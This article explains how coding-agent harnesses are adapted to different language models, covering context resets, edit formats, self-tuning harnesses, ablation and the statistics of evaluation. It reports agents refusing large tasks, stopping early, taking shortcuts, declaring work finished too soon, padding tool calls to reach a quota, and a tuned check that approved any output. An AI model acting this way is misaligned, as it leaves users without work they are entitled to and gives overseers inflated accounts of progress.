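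The list was in JSON because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. The models could still change it by accident. A stricter harness could reject any edit that changes something other than the pass field.

Each later session used a coding agent and followed the same routine, which Prabaker and Wilson set out in their talk:

1. Find the working folder and read the progress file.
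2. Run the setup script and a quick test to confirm that the program works.
3. Choose one feature that does not yet pass.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, start another session with an empty context.

The quick test at the start is useful because an agent that builds on a broken program can hide the existing fault under new code, as a guide from JR Academy points out.

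Wilson says the initializer could write hundreds of features into the feature list, and later sessions then had to implement its design mistakes. Anthropic's next harness therefore had a planner that described the product in general terms and left the technical details to the agents that built it.

### Context anxiety

Resets also fixed the tendency of some models to wrap up or refuse work as if their context window were about to run out. Developers call this "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

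On September 29, 2025, after rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition reported that this was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarized its progress and moved faster to finish tasks. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work unfinished even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise.

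Anthropic had presented this awareness as a feature that would help the model plan its work, but its guide to Sonnet 4.5 warned that the model might try to finish early as it neared the limit. The guide suggested telling the model in the prompt that the harness would compact the conversation automatically, so it should not stop early to save tokens.

Cognition found that instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough and had to repeat them at the end. It also used a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped usage at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of room and stopped taking shortcuts.

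Anthropic had more trouble in its own tests on long-running tasks, where Sonnet 4.5 showed the habit so strongly that compaction couldn't keep the work on track. Anthropic says the habit can continue because compaction shortens the history but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. It doesn't identify what in the shortened history caused the problem. Cognition's report suggests one possible reason, which is that freeing up space does little good if the model misjudges how much it has.

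Context resets fixed the problem. They made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and slowed each run, but Anthropic considered them essential for Sonnet 4.5. It has not published a comparison with Cognition's larger context window, which might have solved the problem with less overhead.

Claude Opus 4.5 no longer showed this habit, which made the resets unnecessary. Anthropic dropped them from its next harness and ran each agent in one continuous session, using automatic compaction to free space in the context window.

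Anthropic's accounts differ on when context anxiety disappeared and how completely. The article about the newer harness says it was "largely" removed in Opus 4.5, while the later post about the company's hosted service says it was gone in that model. In their talk, Prabaker said that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. The two written accounts support the earlier date, but none of the three includes measurements, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

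The other problems that the November harness addressed remained after context anxiety ended. Opus 4.5 still tried to do too much at once and declared projects finished too soon, so an engineer who removed the resets would have had no reason to remove the feature list too.

Cursor's engineers saw similar behavior in a model they do not name. As its context window filled, the model began refusing work on the grounds that the task seemed too big. They reduced this by changing the prompt, without resets. The model may have had a milder form of the problem than Sonnet 4.5, or Anthropic may have chosen a heavier remedy than it needed.

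Some 2026 models still try to wrap up long sessions early, though this has become rarer. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 reports that, in very long sessions, the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand over its work, or cuts the work short. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, so a budget notice can make the agent's behavior worse even when the information is useful. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown where possible, and otherwise telling the model that it has ample context and should continue.

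Other recent models sometimes stop early too, though not necessarily for the same reason. Fable 5.1 may announce its next step and end its turn without taking it, or ask for permission it already has. Anthropic's suggested prompt for this includes a line telling the model not to stop because the session is long. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, lists early stopping in long agent prompts as an issue for Claude Haiku 5.5. It also says that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 track their remaining context, and that Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms.

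Cognition has since had a better experience with long runs. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a Cognition team member describes leaving Fable 5 running overnight and finding that it had made real progress for eight hours. This is a customer story on Anthropic's website, and one successful run does not show how often the model stops early.

Resets can still be useful for models without context anxiety. Anthropic's current guide suggests considering a new context window instead of compaction, because the company's latest models are very good at working out a project's state from its files. Prabaker and Wilson recommend testing both approaches on the specific task. When an audience member proposed fixed points at which a filling window starts to harm a model's work, neither endorsed them.

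## Fitting the harness to a particular model

The context resets that Sonnet 4.5 needed did not help its successor, and models of the same generation can differ just as much. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes how two of Google's Gemma 4 models tried to repair security flaws in real programs. In the same basic harness, the larger model, Gemma-4-31B, ran out of steps or time in 45% of its runs, usually while repeating one command. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B tended to stop early, after a median of 16 steps, with a wrong repair in 60% of its runs and no repair in 32%.

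Claude Opus 5.5 then read the traces and built a harness for each model. The harness for Gemma-4-31B interrupted the model after three repeated commands and told it to write down its current hypothesis before every command. The model's success rate rose from 45.5% to 77.7%. The harness for Gemma-4-E4B had a tool that rebuilt the program and reran the input that had crashed it, and the instructions forbade the model to finish until the tool reported a repair. Its success rate rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. This harness also had a loop detector, but removing it made no measurable difference, which is expected because the model's main problem was stopping too soon.

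### Tools the model knows from training

Models also differ because their developers trained them with different tools. Heule and Katz therefore give each model in Cursor the edit format it was trained to use, which is patches for OpenAI's models and string replacement for Anthropic's.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük (_can1357, 2026) tested how much the edit format matters by introducing small bugs into files from a well-known web library and having 16 models repair them with three formats. With OpenAI's patch format, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed, as did 46.2% of GLM-4.7's. Grok Code Fast 1 repaired 6.7% of the bugs with patches, but 68.3% with another format. The repairs were simple and the models had a description of each bug, so these scores mostly measure whether a model could make an edit at all. The effect on harder work is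 probably smaller.

Some harnesses support several formats for this reason. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agent Aider has 13 and selects one to suit the model, while OpenCode chooses between two.

A tool's layout can matter too. Gupta and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but better with separate tools for the same functions. Most models benefit from seeing line numbers in a file, but Grok had trouble telling them from the text, so the researchers turned them off for that model.

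### How literally a model takes instructions

Heule and Katz find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude copes better with imprecise ones. Cursor describes several consequences in its account of adapting its harness to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the Codex models that OpenAI trains specifically for programming agents. OpenAI's own harness is also called Codex.

- Cursor's prompt included instructions on talking to the user during a turn. Codex models could not send ordinary messages until the turn ended, so Cursor removed all of that text, and the final code improved.
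- Cursor offers every model a tool that lists likely errors in the code. Codex rarely used the tool when it had only the description, and needed an explicit instruction to run it after substantial edits.
- Cursor at one point told Codex not to waste tokens. The model then sometimes refused to continue with large tasks because they would use too many.

Cursor gives no figures for these changes, but it does report the effect of dropping reasoning traces, the model's internal notes between tool calls. When the harness dropped them, GPT-5-Codex's performance on Cursor's own tests fell by 30%. OpenAI saw only a 3% drop for the ordinary GPT-5, though on a different benchmark.

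An instruction that helps one model can also harm another. Gupta and colleagues wanted models to test their assumptions with tools instead of reasoning at length. Telling Claude to make 50 or more tool calls worked, but Gemini and Grok often responded to the same prompt by making empty tool calls until they reached 50. The researchers therefore told those two models only to use tools as much as possible.

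### Adapting the harness to a new model

Cursor gets early access to many models and spends weeks adapting its harness to each one. Its method and a tutorial from NVIDIA suggest the following procedure:

1. Start with the harness of the most similar model you already support.
2. Run a fixed set of tests several times to get a baseline.
3. Read the traces of the failures and look for a common cause.
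4. Make one change that addresses that cause.
5. Rerun the failed tests several times, then the full set, and undo the change if it doesn't help or if other tests get worse.
6. Have colleagues use the agent on their own work, then compare versions with real users.

NVIDIA adapted Deep Agents, LangChain's open-source harness, to its model Nemotron 3 Ultra. One test asked for the last line of a long file. The file-reading tool returned the first 100 lines, and the model answered from those. NVIDIA had the harness add a notice to any full page of results, saying that the file probably continued and explaining how to read the next part. The model had failed all three tests of this kind, but passed them all with the notice. Its average score on the whole test set rose from 94 to 96 out of 127.

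The tool had given no sign that there was more to read, so the notice might also help other models. NVIDIA contrasts it with a fix for a model that fails a test because it confuses "incident alerts" with "incident triage". Adding definitions of those terms would probably help with little beyond that test.

For the last step, Cursor gives different users different versions of the harness. It measures how much of the agent's code is still in the user's project after set periods. It also has a model read users' replies for signs that they are satisfied, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfied, such as pasting in an error report.

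### Keeping a version for each model

Most of the harness can stay the same for every model. In April 2026, LangChain added "profiles" to Deep Agents. Each profile changes only the prompts, tools and hooks that a particular model needs. In *Tuning Deep Agents to Work Well with Different Models*, Trivedy and Daugherty (2026) tested two profiles on difficult tasks from τ²-bench, which involve tool use over several turns of conversation.

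| Model | Shared harness | With its profile | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 33% | 53% | A patch tool, a familiar name for the command tool, and advice to plan and combine file reads |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 53% | Advice to reflect on tool results, and to check files and run tests instead of relying on memory |

Trivedy and Daugherty took these changes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompting guides, but do not say how many tasks they used or how each model performed with the other's profile. Advice to run the tests before saying they pass could help almost any model, so part of the gain may come from better instructions in general.

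Claude Code has a separate system prompt for each model. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu explains that only the newest models get a much shorter prompt, while older ones keep the full text. A designated engineer has to approve every change to the prompt. The team also tests for habits that annoy users, such as finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. Even so, Wu says the team is not completely confident that a given change improves the prompt.

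### Switching models during a conversation

Separate versions of the harness cause problems when a user changes models partway through a task. Cursor switches to the new model's prompts and tools, but the conversation still contains the old model's tool calls, and the new model may try to copy them. Cursor therefore tells the new model that it is taking over and should not call tools it does not have. The first request is also slow and expensive, because the new model cannot use the old one's cache. Summarizing the conversation makes that request cheaper but may leave out important details. Cursor generally recommends staying with one model, or giving the other model a separate job as a subagent.

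Switching models during a task can reduce quality even when both models use the same harness. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model start tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a stronger model from the same company take over. Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per attempt.

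| | Claude models | GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Strong model only | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Switch, keeping the full conversation | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Switch, keeping only the edited files | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Discard everything and restart with the strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

When the strong model continued from the full conversation, it made up less than half of the difference in quality. For the Claude pair, discarding the cheap model's work and starting again cost less and solved more tasks. Restarting also solved the most tasks for the GPT pair, but it cost more than continuing.

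The full conversation did help when the order was reversed, with Opus 4.7 starting and Haiku 4.5 finishing. The pair solved 65.6% of tasks with it and 60.9% with only the files. A harness that has a stronger model take over a failing run should therefore pass on little or none of the conversation, while one that hands the rest of a job to a cheaper model should pass on all of it.

Switching models may do less harm in ordinary conversations. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), switches within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference on the tests.

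### Self-Harness

Adapting a harness by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had each model improve its own harness. The process started with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands, then repeated three stages.

In "weakness mining", the agent attempts a set of visible tasks, and the system groups the failures. Two failures go in the same group only if the grader rejected both results for the same reason, the agent's behavior contributed in the same way, and the same general habit was behind that behavior. Two runs that both ended without a required file might therefore need different fixes.

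The same model then proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one kind of failure. It receives the failure patterns, the parts of the harness it may change, the behavior it should preserve and the edits it has already tried.

Finally, the system tests each edit on the visible tasks and on a second, held-out set whose traces the model never sees. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when:

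Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0, and at least one of them is greater than 0

The system therefore rejects an edit that gains three visible passes but loses one held-out pass, even though the total has risen. It then merges the accepted edits and begins the next round.

The table shows the results on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with some of the edits that each model kept.

| Model | Visible tasks | Held-out tasks | Examples of edits |
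|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% to 50.0% | 40.5% to 61.9% | Create a first version of the required file early; after 50 tool results, stop, summarize the evidence and take the smallest remaining step |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% to 36.0% | 23.8% to 38.1% | Check for missing software first; never retry an identical command; after a tool error, create any required file that is missing |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% | Make changes to settings last across command sessions; move from exploring to building and testing |

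In one task with the old harness, Qwen wrote the required program, failed several times to edit it, and then deleted it. With the new harness, a message after the tool error directed it back to the missing file, and it completed the task.

The held-out gains are less certain than they look. The percentages come from 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax rose from 17 passes to 26 out of 42. The held-out results also helped determine which edits were kept, so some edits may have been kept by luck, which would inflate the final scores. A third set of tasks, used only once at the end, would give a fairer estimate.

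Scores also rose for all three models on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated phone and web apps. GLM-5 gained the most, rising from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld. It had been reading only the first page of a list of payments, for example, and its new instructions were to read every page before changing anything. MiniMax and Qwen ended up with similar instructions, so the problem was not specific to GLM-5.

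Other evidence suggests that a model may not be the best choice to repair its own harness. In *Reinforcement Building*, Gemma-4-31B gained 6.5 points when it built its own harness, but 26.7 when Muse-Glimmer-30B built it.

### Evo-Bench and the limits of automatic tuning

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well nine models could improve a harness that always ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harness began with little more than a command line. Each of the nine had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve it using 160 practice tasks. The researchers then scored each resulting harness on 448 other tasks.

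| | Web search and hard questions | Office work | General agent tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Built by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Built by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best models nearly matched the human score, which combines the results of three specialized harnesses, but most of their gain came from search, where the starting harness had no web tools and the models built some. Those tools gave the agent a new ability rather than correcting a weakness. Gains were small in office work, which depended more on knowing the right procedure. The researchers also chose tasks that were sensitive to the harness and ran each experiment only once.

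Many models found a good harness early and then made it worse. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had a check that approved whatever the agent produced. When GLM-5.2 did the tasks in place of DeepSeek, a harness built by Qwen3.7-Max raised GLM-5.2's overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but cut its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatically tuning the harness works better than trying each task several times. Both methods had the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and no access to the official tests. Across three models, the average score was 68.2% with the original harness, 67.4% after tuning, and 72.3% when the model made five attempts and picked the best. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% after tuning.

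These models started with much higher scores than the ones in *Self-Harness*, so they may have had fewer weaknesses that a harness could fix. Tuning did better in long games with unfamiliar rules, where it beat repeated refinement by 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Tuning may also be cheaper, since a better harness has to be built only once, while making five attempts costs extra on every task.

### Moving a tuned harness to another model

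If a tuned harness corrects the habits of one model, it should help other models less, but the evidence is mixed. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and moved it unchanged to six other models, which all improved by 3.8 to 23.3 points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness tuned with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. *Harness^2* (2026) moved a tuned harness from Gemini 3.5 Flash to GLM-5, which gained 17.3 points on programming tasks, and to Claude Opus 4.8, which gained only 2.6.

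In *VERSE* (2026), by contrast, the average gain from ten transferred harnesses was close to zero. Fixes for errors that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in a command, still helped, but fixes for the original model's habits did not. How well a harness transfers also depends on the tuning method. When *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved harnesses tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Haiku 4.5, one method raised Haiku's score from 30.0% to 35.6%, while another raised it only to 30.2%.

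A harness transferred from one model can also make another perform worse. *Reinforcement Building* gave several models a harness that Muse-Glimmer-30B had built for itself. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell by 12.2 points, but Gemma-4-31B's rose by 24.5, nearly as much as the 26.7 points Gemma gained when Muse-Glimmer built a harness for it. Muse-Glimmer gained nothing from its own harness because it already solved 87.5% of the tasks. The harness seems to have contained sound general procedures that Gemma lacked and that interfered with GPT-OSS's work.

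Further tuning usually helps after a team moves a harness to a different model. In *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026), this tuning added 7.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 2.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A harness tuned for another model is therefore a reasonable starting point, as in Cursor's procedure, but the team should test it against the plain harness before relying on it.

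### The cost of supporting many models

Building another version of the harness can be cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 built the one for Gemma-4-31B in 85 minutes for about $22, plus the cost of running Gemma on the training tasks. In *Evo-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost over $500 per run, while GLM-5.2 came within three points of its score for under $40. Maintenance is a larger burden, because a team that supports eight models has to test every change to the shared code on each of them, and each new model may need its own prompt, tools and baseline error rates.

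Each version can also become too closely fitted to its tests. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) moved a tuned harness to three new sets of classification tasks with the same model. Given 64 attempts at each question, the model was 6 to 11 points less likely to find the right answer at least once with the tuned harness than with the original. Strict testing removes many bad changes. When Opus 5.5 built the two Gemma harnesses, separate tests rejected its proposals in 17 of 22 rounds, including five proposals that lowered the success rate by more than 30 points.

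Supporting only a few models avoids much of this work. Companies that sell models have little reason to tune a harness for a competitor's model, and Bölük argues that none of them will. Bölük also argues that open-source projects will do it, because their contributors use many different models.

Gupta and colleagues compromise by using one harness for every model, with small adjustments where model families really differ. Their harness matched or beat most published scores, which suggests that a team may not need a separate one for each model. The *VERSE* results suggest putting fixes for errors that many models make in the shared harness, and fixes for one model's habits in that model's profile, where the team can delete them when it stops using the model.

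## Removing parts that a newer model no longer needs

A corrective part can stay in a harness long after models stop needing it, because the agent still passes its tests and the only signs may be higher costs and slower runs. Sometimes the old part also does harm, as the reminders about Claude Code's to-do list did. A new model release is a good time to look for such parts, since the team has to rerun its tests anyway.

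### A procedure for each new model

1. List every corrective part, with the failure it addresses, the model that had the problem, and some tasks on which the failure occurred.
2. Run the new model several times in the full harness, and count how often each failure still happens.
3. Turn off one part and rerun the same tasks the same number of times.
4. Compare success, cost and time with the full harness, and count the original failure again.
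5. Remove the part, keep it, or limit it to the tasks or models that still need it.
6. Release the change to a few users first, keep a switch that restores the part, and watch for the failure's return.

The list matters because a part's wording may not show why it was added. An instruction such as "never edit the settings file" could be a real project rule or a fix for a mistake that one old model often made.

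Counting how often the original failure occurs takes far fewer runs than measuring a small change in the success rate. If the agent skips its tests in 3% of runs with a reminder and 11% without it, about 160 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The count is only a warning sign, though, because an agent that skips its tests may still write correct code.

When removing a part does not change the success rate, a team can decide whether to keep it by comparing cost and time. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) reports an experiment in which Naresh Jain had agents build a web service with and without a harness of specifications and self-checks, ten times each. GPT-6 Sol passed all 178 acceptance tests in every run either way, but the harness raised the cost per attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68 and nearly tripled the time. A cheaper model passed in three of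 ten runs without the harness and in all ten with it. A team that uses both models should therefore turn the harness off only for GPT-6 Sol.

### Why parts should go one at a time

Anthropic's Rajasekaran first cut his application-building harness back radically and added some new ideas. The smaller harness performed worse than the original, and he could not tell which of the removed parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and checked how each removal affected the finished program.

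While he was doing this, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and described it as better at planning, handling long tasks and catching its own mistakes. Rajasekaran therefore removed the sprints, the stages in which the building agent worked on one feature at a time. The new model worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

He kept the planner. Without it, the builder started from the one-sentence request without first writing a specification, and produced a program with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, but ran it at the end of the build instead of after each sprint. In the run that produced the music program, which took about 4 hours and cost $124, the evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

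This case illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about whether the sprints were still needed. The earlier game-maker run took longer and cost more, but it used Opus 4.5 and a different request, so the savings may have little to do with removing the sprints. Rajasekaran also added instructions on building AI features during the same period. *Harness design for long-running application development* does not report a run of Opus 4.6 with the sprints.

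Testing the removal of one part at a time can still mislead if two parts cover the same failure. Suppose a reminder tells the agent to run the tests, and a hook runs them anyway when the agent tries to finish. If the team turns off either one, the other can still get the tests run, so neither removal shows a loss. A team that then deletes both loses the protection. It should delete one first, then compare the smaller harness with and without the other.

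Parts can also depend on each other. *Harness^2* removed groups of parts from a tuned harness that had raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score from 72.4 to 80.8. The score fell by 1.5 points without the prompt changes, 3.7 without the scripts, and 5.3 without the skills (instructions the agent loads as needed). These losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the 8.4-point gain. Some groups may work partly through others, as when following a skill involves running a script, though chance could also explain a gap of this size. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), removing the ledger also removed a gate and a checkpoint that relied on it, so that ablation measured the combined effect of removing all three.

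Ten parts have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to test. A quicker safeguard is to compare the reduced harness with the original. If performance drops more than expected from the separate tests, the team can put the deleted parts back one by one.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Identical runs of an agent can produce quite different scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 because of a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and that task showed no difference.

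Larger tests are also noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs each of several agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but setting it to zero did not remove this variation. It also cut one agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that lowers the temperature to get steadier results may get results that don't apply to the agent at its usual temperature.

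As calculated earlier, one run on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a standard error of about 5 points when the pass rate is 60%. A comparison contains the error of both scores, which raises the standard error of the difference to about 7 points if the two sets of results are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 57%, a team would need this many independent trials of each version:

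n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real loss, called power. If each trial used a separate task, the benchmark would need about 47 times as many tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Pairing reduces this number. The team runs both versions on the same tasks and compares the results task by task, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Wang and colleagues, who built RiseHarness, ran one agent four times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It passed 60 tasks every time and failed 9 every time, so all the variation between runs came from the other 20.

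*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software for paired comparisons. One of its methods, McNemar's test, uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Suppose that, out of 89 tasks, an agent passes eight only with a certain part and five only without it. The part seems to add three passes, or 3.4 percentage points, but if it had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur 58% of the time.

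Repeating each task reduces the remaining noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect. With equal numbers of runs and equal noise in both versions, it becomes:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + 2v/K) / n)

- δ is the smallest loss that the test has an 80% chance of detecting.
- n is the number of tasks.
- K is the number of times each version attempts each task.
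- v is the average variance between runs of the same task.
- ω² is the variance in the part's true effect from one task to another.

Bjarnason's team found that scores on 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points between runs, which implies a v of about 0.11 (0.015² × 500). The table uses that value and sets ω² to zero, which is right if only the results on these particular tasks matter.

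| Runs of each version | Smallest detectable loss, 89 tasks | Smallest detectable loss, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 5 | 6.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 22 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |

With pairing, detecting a 3-point loss on 89 tasks takes 22 runs of each version, or about 2,000 trials per version. That is less than half the number needed without pairing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Bjarnason and colleagues, who calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on 500 tasks takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

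Pairing and repetition work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the smallest statistically significant score difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The estimate is 11 points with neither method, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

More runs cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks. A part may matter a lot for a few kinds of task and not at all for the rest, which makes ω², the variance of its effect across tasks, large. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited answers could not lower it below about 6.6 points. Lowering it further would take more questions.

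### What "no measurable loss" can mean

If a test finds no significant loss, the true loss is probably smaller than the test could detect, but it may not be zero. A single run of each version on 89 tasks could easily miss a 10-point loss. GPT-6 Sol passed ten times out of ten in Jain's experiment, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

A better approach is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and remove a part only if the results rule out a larger one. In the invented example below, a team runs each version ten times on 500 tasks and accepts a loss of up to 2 points.

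| Part turned off | Change in success, with 95% confidence interval | Change in cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reminder every ten calls | −0.2 points (−1.5 to +1.1) | −1% | Remove |
| Reviewer on every task | −0.9 points (−2.2 to +0.4) | −35% | Run more tests, or keep it for difficult tasks |
| Test run before finishing | −4.1 points (−5.4 to −2.8) | −12% | Keep |
| Fixed task list | +1.8 points (+0.5 to +3.1) | −6% | Remove |

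Removing the reviewer could mean a loss of more than 2 points, because the confidence interval includes losses that large. A team that looked only at statistical significance would remove the reviewer, since the measured change is not significant.

The team should also check that its tests work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Kaplan, that includes two such checks. The first compares a model with itself, so any difference must be noise. The second introduces changes with known effects, which the test ought to detect. For a harness, the team could run the full version twice to measure the noise, then remove a part that it knows the agent needs and see whether the tests detect the loss.

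Small losses can add up. Ten deletions that each lower the score by half a point would lower it by 5 points in total, even if every one passed its own test. Testing many parts also produces false alarms, since about one in 20 useless parts will show a significant effect by chance. Chandrahas's software can correct for this.

An average test score does not reliably reveal rare accidents. If removing a rule makes the agent delete a user's files once in 1,000 runs, there is a 61% chance that this won't happen in 500 test runs. The score also leaves out anything the tests don't grade, such as whether people find the code easy to read.

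### The shorter system prompt in Claude Code

Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) that it had cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newest models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. The announcement does not give the number of tasks or runs, or the smallest loss the tests could have detected.

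One deleted rule was for Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Another was not to create planning or analysis documents unless the user asked. The rule on comments was wrong for some complex code and for users who wanted more documentation. The new prompt's instruction is to write code like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

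Rules like these also conflicted with other instructions. In its transcripts, Anthropic found requests that contained both an instruction to document the code as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the conflict first.

Another problem was that the old prompt required Claude to verify every change to a user interface, even when the user only wanted a quick edit to a line of text. Cat Wu told Willison that the new prompt includes the reason interface changes need testing and an instruction to run the program after larger ones. Wu is not fully satisfied with this either, because it doesn't define what counts as a larger change.

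Anthropic also removed examples of how to use tools, because newer models tended to stay too close to them. It deleted repeated instructions, which were there because older models sometimes needed a rule stated twice. But it moved some of the 80% instead of deleting it. The guidance on verification and code review is now in skills, and the instructions for using tools are in the tool descriptions.

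Anthropic kept the full prompt for older models because they needed its strict rules. Without the rules, those models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted rules that would sometimes be wrong. Anthropic reports that its newer models have better judgment and can make decisions about comments without explicit rules.

*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* reports that Anthropic had already removed a ban on comments from Claude Code in September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rule it deleted in 2026 had much the same purpose, so Anthropic seems to have restored a restriction on comments in between. It does not explain why, but the unwanted comments may have come back.

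OpenAI also recommends shorter prompts for GPT-5.6. In guidance that Willison quotes, it reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of its own coding tests and cut costs by 33 to 67%. If those results are typical, an overlong prompt lowers a model's performance as well as raising costs.

### The Claude Code problems of spring 2026

Anthropic's tests had missed a harmful change to the same prompt three months earlier. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the company added a line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no loss, and released it on April 16.

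While investigating user complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that a line meant as a correction had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which only this broader testing revealed. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

A bug in another change removed too much from the context. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the harness deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

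Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, after its tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. It reversed this in April because users preferred better work. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality also go through a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic's claim that the 80% cut caused no measurable loss is more credible because these controls were already in place, but the tests could still have missed a small loss.

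### Cursor's early guardrails

When Cursor built its coding agent in late 2024, models were much worse at choosing what to read. The harness showed the model lint errors (warnings about likely mistakes in the code) and type errors after every edit. It returned more of a file when the model asked for too few lines, and it limited how many tools the model could call in one turn. It also supplied the folder layout and relevant pieces of code at the start of each session.

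Heule and Katz report that most of these guardrails were removed long ago. The harness still provides a few basic facts, such as the operating system and recently viewed files, but the model now finds most of the information it needs. They give no results for removing any single guardrail, so it is unclear which ones had stopped helping and which had begun to interfere.

The error check used to run automatically for every model. It is now an optional tool, and Codex has an explicit instruction to use it because it rarely did so without one.

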